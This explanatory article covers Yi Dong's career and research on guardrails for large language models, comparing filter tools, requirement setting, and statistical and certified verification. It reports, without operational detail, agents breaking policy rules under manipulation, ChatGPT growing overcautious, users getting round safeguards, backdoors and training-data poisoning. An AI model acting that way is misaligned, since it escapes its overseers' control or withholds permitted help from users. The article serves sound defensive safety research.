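# Yi Dong on building guardrails and safety layers for large language models

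## Yi Dong's career, and what a guardrail for a language model does

Yi Dong is a lecturer in artificial intelligence at the University of Liverpool. He works on the safety of systems with machine-learned parts, and since 2023 much of that work has been about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Companies that offer such a model to the public usually add software, called a guardrail, that checks what users type and what the model answers, and can block or change either. Dong and his co-authors think developers should build guardrails the way engineers build car and aircraft software, by setting out requirements, building to them, and verifying the result before release.

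### From power grids to language models

Dong trained as an electrical engineer. According to the University of Southampton, he studied at Southeast University in Nanjing in 2013–14, did a master's at Newcastle in 2015–16, and did a PhD at Manchester from 2017 to 2021. His doctorate was in electrical and electronic engineering, and he names Zhengtao Ding and Zhirun Hu as his supervisors on an older homepage. His earliest papers in the University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* are about managing demand in a smart grid, how the owner of a storage battery should bid in the next day's electricity market, and short-term load forecasting.

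In 2021 he moved to Liverpool as a research associate under Xiaowei Huang, a computer scientist whose group studies trustworthy AI, and much of his work turned to robots. Nobody can tell from the code what a robot with a learned controller will do in every situation, so Dong and colleagues worked on ways to estimate how reliable these robots are. He went to Southampton in 2023 as a New Frontiers Fellow in Trustworthy AI. The University of Liverpool's *Dr Yi Dong* page now lists him as a lecturer in its School of Computer Science and Informatics.

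Several researchers publish under the name Yi Dong. The computer-science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number, and the one at Liverpool is "Yi Dong 0002". "Yi Dong 0001" is in the automation department of Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The two are easy to confuse because the Liverpool Dong also studied in Nanjing and started out in control engineering.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, funded the guardrail work through a 2023–24 project called "Safeguarding Large Language Models". The University of Liverpool's *Projects* page lists Dong as principal investigator and Huang and Ronghui Mu as collaborators, and Dong's own list, *PI Projects*, gives the amount as £30,000. A much larger related project, RobustifAI, runs from June 2025 to May 2028 with €9.3 million from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme.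 It aims to make generative AI more robust by combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. Liverpool's page lists Huang as principal investigator and Dong as a collaborator. Both men had earlier worked on SOLITUDE (2020–22), a defence-funded project to build a safety argument, a structured case that a system is safe enough to use, for underwater vehicles with learned components.

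The papers that matter most for his position on language models are these:

- *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023). Dong is first of nine authors, though a 2021 preprint with a slightly different title had him fourth.
- *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal 2024), which asks how engineers' methods of verification and validation apply to such models. Dong is fifth of seventeen authors, and Huang is first.
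- Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (preprint February, conference July). Dong is first of nine authors; he and Mu contributed equally, and Huang is the corresponding author. Liverpool lists it under its later title, *Position: Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design*.
- Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (preprint June 2024, journal October 2025). Dong is first of twelve authors, again with Mu as an equal contributor.

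In a 2026 paper, Dong and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and propose protecting them with several layers instead of one filter. Dong did all of this work with co-authors, so "Dong's view" of guardrails means a position he took with them.

### What counts as a guardrail

The 2024 guardrails paper is a position paper that argues for a way of working. Dong and colleagues also ran some tests, and found that certain known weaknesses of language models were gone but other tricks still worked on ChatGPT. They define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, typically the model's input, its output or both, and determines "if and how some enforcement actions can be taken" to reduce the risk they carry. In their example of a request connected with child exploitation, the guardrail may stop the request before the model processes it, or alter the answer until it is harmless.

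A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged. The usual way to make the model itself safer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust its weights so that it produces more of the kind people preferred. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet cannot adjust its weights, and retraining a large model is expensive even for those who can. The disadvantage of a guardrail is that this kind of filter can use only the text that passes through it.

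Dong and colleagues treat the general accuracy of answers as the model's responsibility, not the guardrail's. They concede that this division "might not be" clear for robustness, meaning steady performance when someone has tampered with the input. They also want a multidisciplinary team to decide what a guardrail must enforce in a given use.

### One prompt through three tools

The paper examines Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. Dong and colleagues chose these three because they were open source and the team had managed to reproduce them. They left out products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google because these were closed or had too little documentation.

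Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chat assistant, "My ex-husband changed the password on his account. How do I get back in?"

**Llama Guard** is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. The original version was based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The bank's software pastes the customer's message into a template that contains a list of categories and an instruction to check the message for unsafe content. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes one template for the user's message and another for the assistant's answer, and developers can add their own categories, so the bank could add "access to another person's account". Llama Guard then writes a verdict. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, version 3 writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, from a standard list of fourteen that ranges from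 violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters.

Llama Guard supplies only a verdict, so the bank's own software has to turn "unsafe" into a refusal. If the message passes, the assistant's answer goes through the second template before the customer sees it. Because the category list is ordinary text, the bank can change its policy without training anything, but the verdict then depends on how well the model interprets that text. Two people might well disagree about whether this customer is locked out of a formerly shared account or trying to break into someone else's, and Dong and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the classifier's answer.

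**NeMo Guardrails**, from the chip maker Nvidia, matches what a customer says to examples written in advance. (The paper calls it "Nvidia NeMo", which is also the name of Nvidia's wider toolkit for building models.) The bank's developers write these examples in a small programming language called Colang, along with what the assistant should do about each kind of request. They might list a dozen ways of asking about someone else's account and attach a flow that tells the assistant to decline and then give the helpline number.

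When the message arrives, a small embedding model turns it into a vector, a long row of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A nearest-neighbour search finds the stored examples closest to it. After that a large language model does much of the work, in three calls:

1. It receives examples and up to five candidate intents, and returns one refined statement of what the user wants. The developers set its randomness to zero here so that the same message gives the same result.
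2. It receives the stored flows most similar to the situation, and returns the assistant's next step.
3. It receives the five most relevant kinds of reply along with any useful background text, and writes the message that the customer reads.

Every later step depends on the search. If the ex-husband message is closer to the examples for "I forgot my password" than to those for other people's accounts, the tool starts the wrong flow and may give the customer instructions for a reset. Dong and colleagues therefore say that the tool's effectiveness depends on how well the nearest-neighbour method performs.

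**Guardrails AI** focuses on the form of the answer. The developers use an XML format called RAIL to specify what a valid reply looks like. The bank's specification might require a short message and a code for the department that should follow up. The tool turns this specification into a "guard" around the model. If a reply lacks the department code, the guard sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new reply against the same specification.

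A fluent, correctly formatted explanation of how to get into the ex-husband's account would pass such a check. To catch it, the developers have to add a classifier that judges content, which brings the same uncertainties as Llama Guard. The version of the tool examined in the paper handled only text.

Dong and colleagues sort Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI by how they combine learning with rules. They describe the first two as learned systems that make the decision themselves, with symbols only as input and output, and Guardrails AI as a mainly rule-based procedure that uses learned classifiers. *Dynamic coherence windows* (2026), a paper on measuring the structure of AI output, instead lists NeMo Guardrails with Guardrails AI as an example of rule-based filtering. Both descriptions of NeMo Guardrails are fair, because its flows are explicit rules that a person can read and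 correct, but a learned measure of similarity selects which rule applies. That selection is harder to check than the rules themselves.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta calls its "latest safeguard model", came out in April 2025. It has twelve billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, judges images as well as text. Its future is now less certain, because Meta built it to accompany the freely downloadable Llama models and has since turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Life After Llama* (2026). NeMo Guardrails is still a standard reference point in research papers, though citations are weak evidence of how many firms use it.

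Guardrails AI changed the most. Harvey (2026), which sells AI agents for legal work, announced in September 2026 that it had bought the firm, and said the open-source framework was downloaded more than 250,000 times a month. By then the firm had also built Snowglobe, a simulator in which synthetic users test an agent before real users do. Guardrails AI had scheduled the shutdown of its private registry of ready-made checks, and of the service that ran them on its own servers, for a month before the sale. The checks are now ordinary public Python packages.

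### The survey of safeguards

The position paper covers three tools and four groups of requirements. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the survey, describes six tools and eight properties that a guardrail might enforce, reviews attacks and defences, and then returns to how to design a complete guardrail. It lists about forty published ways around a model's safeguards, and cites tests in which three external filters, including NeMo Guardrails, lowered the average success rate of such attacks only marginally.

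The three added tools stretch the idea of a guardrail. TruLens records what a language-model application does and scores it, for example on whether an answer sticks to its source documents. Guidance AI and LMQL act while the model is writing. A developer sets a template or constraint, and the software allows only words or word fragments that fit it. TruLens hardly qualifies under the 2024 definition, since the survey describes it as "designed not to constrain LLM inputs and outputs". LMQL fits the definition better, but it works on the model's probabilities for each next fragment, so it needs more access to the model than the "black-box" label for guardrails suggests.

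The survey sets the six tools against the eight properties as follows.

| Property | Llama Guard | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | TruLens | Guidance AI | LMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (made-up content) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fairness | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Privacy | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Robustness | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Toxicity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
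| Legality | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Out-of-distribution input (unlike the training data) | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |

The empty row is robustness, by which Dong and colleagues mean a model's ability to keep performing when its input contains typing errors or changes meant to cause a mistake. A tool can earn a tick for toxicity by catching abusive text as people normally write it, yet miss the same abuse when someone disguises it. This is a serious gap in a safety filter, because the people most determined to get harmful output are also the most likely to rework their prompts.

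The ticks deserve some caution because they show which abilities a tool has without scoring them, so two tools with a tick in the same row may differ greatly in how well they do the job. The survey notes that the field has no standard benchmark comparable to ImageNet, the picture collection that let researchers compare image classifiers on equal terms. The hallucination row looks especially generous. The survey explains that NeMo Guardrails has the model answer the same prompt again, twice by default, and checks whether the new answers agree with the first. It doesn't explain how Llama Guard detects hallucinations, and Llama Guard has little beyond its own training to go on when it judges whether a stated fact is true.

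The table is also best read as a description of the tools in mid-2024. Every tick and dash in the October 2025 journal version matches the June 2024 preprint, and the journal text still describes Llama Guard as built on Llama 2, half a year after Llama Guard 4 appeared.

The journal version adds material on multimodal models, which handle images, video or sound as well as text, and a second table, which matches the six tools to real-world uses such as chatbots, content moderation and cyber defence. Some of the table's evidence is thin. The survey names Amazon as an online retailer that uses guardrails in customer service, but the reference is a blog post from Amazon's cloud business about using NeMo Guardrails with SageMaker JumpStart, a service for the cloud division's own customers. The post shows that the tool was available, but not that Amazon's shop relied on it. The authors call guardrails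 "necessary, though not sufficient" for a trustworthy system, and say that developers must combine them with other safety measures and keep improving them.

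## Deciding what a guardrail should enforce

Whoever installs a guardrail still has to decide what it should block. The bank in the earlier example could give Llama Guard a category called "access to another person's account", but it would then have to decide whether that covers a widow who is settling her husband's affairs. Dong and colleagues think that setting requirements is often the hardest part of building a guardrail, and that a team from several disciplines should do it. Their argument goes like this:

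1. Requirements depend on the context. A model for crime prevention must be able to discuss guns, though a general filter might treat the word as a sign of danger. AI law also differs between countries, and privacy can matter less inside a company than in public.
2. Requirements conflict with one another, for instance fairness with privacy. A lender that wants to check whether its assistant treats ethnic groups equally may have to record its customers' ethnicity.
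3. Fairness and toxicity are hard to define precisely, especially without a concrete context.
4. A fixed toxicity threshold therefore lacks justification. Filters of this kind predict how toxic a text is and block everything above a set score, but nobody has shown that the score is right for the use at hand.
5. So a multidisciplinary team should work out the requirements for each use, and justify and validate them.

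The complaint about thresholds is a little too strong. A firm can test a threshold on its own messages and count the insults the filter misses and the innocent messages it blocks. But testing can't determine how many of each the firm should accept, and people who know the customers can help decide that.

The argument is weakest where Dong and colleagues recommend a multidisciplinary team, a step they introduce with "We believe". They give no example of such a team writing a guardrail's requirements, and they don't compare one with engineers working alone. They show that requirements are hard to set, which is a reason to try such a team, but it remains unclear whether the team would build a better guardrail.

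They rely instead on two ideas from other fields. One is socio-technical theory, which comes from the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth studied coal mining around 1950. They found that new machinery fell short of expectations partly because it broke up the small groups in which miners had worked. The lesson is to treat people and technology as interdependent parts of one system. For example, the bank's guardrail might refuse a request and refer the customer to a helpline. The refusal does more harm at night because the helpline is closed, which the helpline's manager knows but the engineer may not.

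The "whole system approach" brings local stakeholders together to work continuously on one integrated solution. Dong and colleagues write that it has succeeded in healthcare, citing a review of diabetes management in American primary care and another of efforts to improve healthcare workers' wellbeing. Both subjects differ greatly from specifying software. Dong and colleagues also give no procedure for settling disagreements within the team, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to develop the methods the team would follow.

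### Safety against usefulness

The paper's main example of a conflict is between safety and what it calls intelligence. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who asked ChatGPT the same questions in March and June of that year. Its replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and it declined to answer opinion surveys more often. Dong's team saw similar caution when they asked ChatGPT what it would do if it were invisible. The GPT-3.5 version listed possible actions, such as helping people, while the GPT-4 version replied that it had no physical form.

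The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't show that it has lost a capability. A model fine-tuned to give short answers may still be able to write long ones. They thought fine-tuning and the choice of test questions probably explained GPT-4's apparent decline, though they agreed that such drift makes it hard to build a reliable product on the model. Dong and colleagues accept the distinction and connect it to a psychological theory in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. They place social norms under opportunity and want guardrails to handle them.

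This reply also weakens the example. If fine-tuning shortened the answers, the change happened inside the model, whereas a guardrail in the paper's sense works outside it. Length is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a 140-character refusal helps the user about as much as a 600-character one.

Safety conflicts with other requirements because the easiest way to make an assistant safe is to have it refuse every sensitive question. Dong and colleagues suggest measuring creativity alongside safety, and deciding for each task which requirements are critical and which can be relaxed. They doubt that a general framework can resolve every conflict, and would design guardrails for specific, well-defined situations.

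To compare guardrails that have several goals, they recommend the Pareto front, a concept from optimisation. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Suppose that the bank tries four settings, with these invented results:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests answered |
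|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 70% |
| Medium | 93% | 88% |
| Lenient | 80% | 97% |
| Old | 90% | 85% |

The bank can discard the old setting, because the medium one dominates it. The other three form the front, and choosing among them means trading some of one goal for more of the other. If the bank gets 10,000 requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, moving from medium to strict stops five more harmful requests but turns away 1,782 more harmless ones, or about 356 for each additional harmful request stopped. That trade might be worth making if each harmful request could empty an account, but it would be absurd if they were only insults.

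So the front removes bad options, but people still have to make the hard choice among the rest. It also removes fewer options as the number of goals grows, because a setting can stay on the front by doing well on just one of them. If the bank used all eight properties from the 2025 survey as goals, it might not be able to discard many settings.

### Learned parts and rules

Current guardrail tools apply each written rule independently, and it's unclear what they should do when two rules conflict. For building the guardrail after a team has set its requirements, Dong and colleagues recommend a method from requirements engineering that combines logic with decision theory. They also recommend a neural-symbolic system, in which learned components handle common cases, which have plenty of data, and explicit rules handle rare ones. A person can inspect the rules, so users can get an explanation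 of at least some decisions.

Dong and colleagues sort existing tools using a numbered classification of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails are Type 1 because they are learned systems, while Guardrails AI, which is mainly rule-based, is Type 2. When requirements conflict, they think developers may need a system that couples the two approaches more closely, such as Type 6, where symbolic reasoning takes place inside the neural network. Their example is Pointer Networks, a 2015 design that produces its answer by selecting items from its input. It can learn, for instance, to order a list of cities into a short round trip.

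That falls far short of weighing privacy against fairness. Type 6 also loses much of the appeal of rules, because a person can read a rule in Colang but can't easily read one that a network has absorbed into its weights. Rules help with rare cases only if somebody has anticipated them.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) instead propose using rules wherever a developer can state a requirement exactly, however common the case. They studied LLM agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, for example, ordinary code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer. Other rules require the customer to confirm an action, and some replace the model's wording with a fixed template.

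They analysed the written policies of three benchmarks, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%, and simple checks were enough for 88 of those. They then ran the agents with and without these rules in force, giving both versions the full policy in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
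|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, it broke a rule in 62% of runs. With the guardrails on, no agent broke a rule, but this was guaranteed because the code rejects every forbidden action. The figures for completed tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues cite the 2025 survey by Dong's team for the concern that guardrails make a system less useful, but they found no such loss of usefulness. The airline agent's gains in completed tasks could be chance, as there were only 50 tasks, while the in-car agent's gain was statistically significant. The medical assistant's gain was significant against the version in the table, but not against a cruder one that completed 64% of tasks. A likely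 reason for the gains is that a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something else.

This is good evidence for the symbolic half of the neural-symbolic proposal and against confining rules to rare cases, but it doesn't extend to everything a guardrail has to judge. Hong and colleagues found no rule that could keep an agent's tone neutral or stop it from making up facts. They also had trouble with an instruction to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, because someone has to interpret what counts as asking. A developer could make the rule exact by requiring the word "compensation", but the agent would then ignore a customer who writes "I want my money back". Toxicity and fairness seem to need much more of this kind of interpretation than checking who owns a ticket does.

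### Does the context matter as much as the paper claims?

Later evidence favours Dong and colleagues' view that context is important. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, and found that 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only seven had verifiable requirements. Five of those had rules covering all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules.

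The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. Rules could enforce 34 of its requirements. One was already in place and the team programmed 23 more, but they left out the other ten because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. Those ten omissions are better evidence for a multidisciplinary team than anything in the position paper. But the software researchers programmed about two-thirds of the 34 without a doctor, and nobody tested whether a hospital would have chosen the same requirements.

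In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models against rules from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies and generated more than 100,000 examples, some safe and some unsafe. They scored each model out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct.

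Scores varied widely between domains. Llama Guard 4 got 83.5 on cybersecurity and 58.5 on finance, but only 5.3 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian got 90.4 on finance and 63.8 on code generation. Newer versions don't improve evenly. On Instagram's rules, the average score of the Llama Guard series rose from 29.4 in the first version to 60.5 in the fourth, but its score on hate speech fell from 77.7 to 73.4 between the third and the fourth.

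A low score may mean only that the developers never designed the filter for those rules. That is still a problem for a bank choosing a product, because a filter with a good general reputation may miss most of what the bank needs to stop. A filter that covers the right rule can also fail under attack. When adversarial text was added to unsafe examples that five leading models had all caught, the most robust model, WildGuard, missed about 20% of them, and the larger Granite Guardian missed 93%.

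To build the benchmark, Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract rules from existing documents by regulators, professional bodies and companies. Instead of assembling a team for every guardrail, a developer could save money by starting from the same documents and calling on experts mainly for gaps and conflicts. This would work less well outside the West, because most of the documents come from Western institutions.

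### Classifiers that read a written policy

Another option is a classifier that takes the deployer's own policy as input each time it judges a text. The original Llama Guard worked from a list of categories in its prompt, and OpenAI took the idea further in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict along with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the next day without retraining the model.

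This deals with much of the problem of context with little effort, but the models make many mistakes. In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, slightly ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2% and behind an internal OpenAI tool at 52.2%. Scores on single policies were much better, with an F1 of about 80 on a public set of chatbot conversations. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reading a policy every time is slow and expensive.

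Someone still has to write the policy that a guardrail enforces. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that "even experienced teams often struggle" to turn safety goals into precise rules, because the task needs both subject expertise and deep knowledge of AI. The company released ready-made policies on risks such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, with advice from the outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. It called the policies a starting point and urged developers to adapt them.

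That is close to what Dong and colleagues advise, even though it comes from a supplier of the rival technology. The two disagree mainly about scale. OpenAI had experts help write a default once for thousands of developers, while Dong and colleagues want a group of experts to work out the requirements for each specific context. The shared default is far cheaper and may well be enough for a homework app. A dedicated team is easier to justify where mistakes are serious and local practice varies, as in a care home.

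### What Dong's own projects did

Dong is one of fourteen co-authors on *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), a workshop study. The researchers invited four older members of the public and four professionals with experience of research in care homes, and seated the two groups at separate tables so that neither would dominate. The participants tried out sensors, such as smartwatches and headsets that record brain activity, and saw four robots. They then discussed where such machines might be useful, starting with a robot that helps to serve meals.

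The professionals objected to robots feeding residents. They said that feeding a resident is a chance to build rapport and check how the person is doing, and that carers sometimes have to weigh a resident's health against the freedom to eat what he or she likes. They preferred robots that carry bedsheets behind the scenes and sensors that help detect falls. Members of the public were more open to robots in social roles, and some liked the idea of a robot pet. The professionals refused to have their own stress levels monitored, even to allocate work more efficiently, because they expected managers to use the data to cut costs.

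An engineer working alone might easily have missed that last requirement, so the workshop shows why one would ask. But only eight people took part, and none were care-home residents or managers, though owners and managers are legally responsible if something goes wrong. Boudouraki and colleagues recommend bringing in managers, relatives, cleaners and IT staff. They didn't try to settle the disagreements they found, and they built no guardrail.

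CulturAI, where Dong lists himself as the lead investigator at Liverpool, is less closely related to guardrails. According to the University of Southampton, the project set out to develop a culturally sensitive way of writing prompts for generative AI, with the help of the communities concerned. It has since turned to image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney. Dong isn't on the team list on CulturAI's website, and he didn't co-author the project's 2025 preprint, *Back to the Communities*, in which Kiden, Peter and colleagues present a method for judging how sensitively such generators portray different cultures. The workshops behind the preprint involved 59 people, many more than the care-home study. They dealt with how to evaluate pictures and left open how a developer would turn a community's judgements into a rule that a filter can enforce.

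## Certifying that a guardrail works

Once a team has settled what a guardrail must enforce, somebody has to check that the guardrail enforces it. Engineers divide this job in two: verification checks a system against its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, asked which of the existing methods would work on language models. They sort what can go wrong into three classes:

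- Inherent issues, which better data and training can reduce but not readily remove. In August 2023 the team told five chatbots that Adam's wife is Eve and his daughter is Alice, then asked who Alice is to Eve. Four replied that she was Eve's granddaughter.
- Attacks. Someone might plant false training data, for example, or hide a "backdoor" that makes the model misbehave whenever a trigger word appears.
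- Unintended bugs. A fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories, and may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of its paying subscribers.

A guardrail can catch some errors and attacks, but it reads only the conversation, so it would have missed the chat-history bug.

Huang and colleagues describe four kinds of remedy. Falsification and evaluation involve trying to make the model fail and measuring how often it does. The goal of verification is a mathematical guarantee, and because it takes a lot of resources, they would reserve it for models that have already passed the evaluation. Runtime monitors check the model after release, much as a guardrail does. Regulation and ethical use address the risks that technology can't remove, since it may be impossible to build a model that nobody can abuse.

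### What carries over from smaller networks

Researchers developed most of these methods for much smaller networks, especially ones that classify images. Huang and colleagues thought that many would fail on large language models. One family, which includes interval bound propagation, calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce. This requires access to the model's weights and far too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Methods that only send queries to the model looked more promising, but the versions for language didn't scale up either. The team knew of no research that had verified a large language model.

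Testing is easier to transfer, but a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Methods that generate test cases also rely on putting inputs in order, which is hard to do with texts but not with numbers. Huang and colleagues were more hopeful about monitors that detect backdoors and tampered inputs, provided that developers have access to the model's internal activations. They were less sure about monitors for unfamiliar input, because most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell what is unfamiliar. Good tools already existed for checking some outputs. A compiler can check whether generated code will run, and a theorem prover can check mathematics.

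Guardrails should be easier to verify than the models they protect, since a guardrail can be a small network that gives a yes-or-no answer. The survey barely addresses this. It calls guardrails "a very thin layer of protection" and says only that it would be interesting to discuss whether they should be verified too.

### From patches to guarantees

In their 2024 position paper, Dong and colleagues argue that a guardrail should come with a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. Defences that stop known attacks tend to fail against stronger ones, so a developer who patches a filter after each attack will have to keep patching it indefinitely. The guarantee could be deterministic or statistical, and they would use it as a score for comparing guardrails.

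There is good evidence that testing misses flaws. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. But an endless cycle of patches can still be worthwhile. Banks have fought card fraud this way for decades, and each patch makes the next attack more expensive.

Verification methods also differ in the strength of the guarantees they give. Dong and colleagues rank them on a scale from 0 to 10 borrowed from Dalrymple and colleagues. They put the common practice of trying out attacks at level 1 and some testing methods at level 5 or 6. Methods that sample a system's behaviour and derive a statistical guarantee, including Dong's own work on reliability, go between 7 and 9. The scale doesn't measure how much a guarantee covers, so a level-9 guarantee about typing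 errors would not protect against a customer who lies about whose account it is.

Dong and colleagues suggest using the V-model for the whole development process. It pairs each stage of development with a test. Developers work down one arm of the V from requirements to design to code, then up the other, testing the code, the assembled system and finally whether the product meets the requirements. At the bank, the people who write the requirement "don't help customers into other people's accounts" would decide how to test for compliance before anyone builds the guardrail. This is sensible but slow for software that may need a new patch every week, because each patch ought to go through the tests again.

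### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from counting failures. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the quantity to estimate as the probability that a system misclassifies the next random input. For text it is a sum over all possible inputs x:

λ = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

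Here I(x) is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x is the next input in real use, so a mistake on a common request counts more than a mistake on a rare one.

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from those its customers send, and the guardrail catches them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of catching all 3,000 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If it gets 100 harmful requests a day, that means at most about one gets through every ten days on average. With a single failure in the 3,000 tests, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

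If no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, the bank would need three million tests without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that statement is only about 63%.

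The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the bank writes 30 prompts and rewords each a hundred times, it has far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If the guardrail fails and the developers patch it, a clean result on the same prompts no longer supports the bound, because they fitted the patch to those prompts. The assumption about real use is even harder to satisfy. An attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it and tell others, so next month's harmful requests may not resemble the bank's sample at all.

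### The safety argument

A failure rate is only one piece of evidence, and a safety argument connects it to the claim that the whole system is safe enough. In the reliability paper, Dong and colleagues build a template for such an argument and try it on underwater and ground vehicles. The top claim, that the vehicle is "acceptably safe", is vague, so they replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. They also add a side-claim to explain why meeting the list makes the vehicle safe enough. They then break the requirements down until each part rests on evidence, such as a bound on how often the vehicle's image classifier is wrong.

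They look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A multidisciplinary team goes through the system with guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no", and asks what each deviation would cause. For the bank's guardrail, "too little" might mean that a thief gets instructions for a reset, and "too much" that a customer can't report a stolen card. This would give the team in the position paper a starting point, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about the hazards they find.

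Somebody also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. British regulators ask for risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, while French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues say there is no accepted practice yet for systems with learned parts, but they think comparing them with average human performance is promising. The bank could measure how often its call-centre staff let the wrong person into an account, which seems a much better basis for a target than a round number.

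### Randomized smoothing

Counting failures bounds how often a filter goes wrong across many inputs. Randomized smoothing instead guarantees the verdict on one input against every sufficiently small change to it. The usual formula comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For a classifier, the method works like this:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
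2. Classify all the copies and return the most common verdict.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the most common verdict and an upper bound p_B on that of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed verdict. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, the calculation used for the bank's 3,000 clean tests puts p_A at at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, and R rises to about 1.55. Raising σ also increases R, but the added noise makes the input harder to recognise, so p_A tends to fall. The guarantee is statistical because p_A and p_B are estimated from samples.

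The radius measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.64 covers an attacker who changes one of those numbers by 64% of its range, or all of them by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps, but it doesn't cover turning the picture upside down.

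Numerical noise can't be added to words, so text needs a different kind of noise. Huang and colleagues describe RanMASK, which hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a majority vote on the results.

### Smoothing in a team of agents

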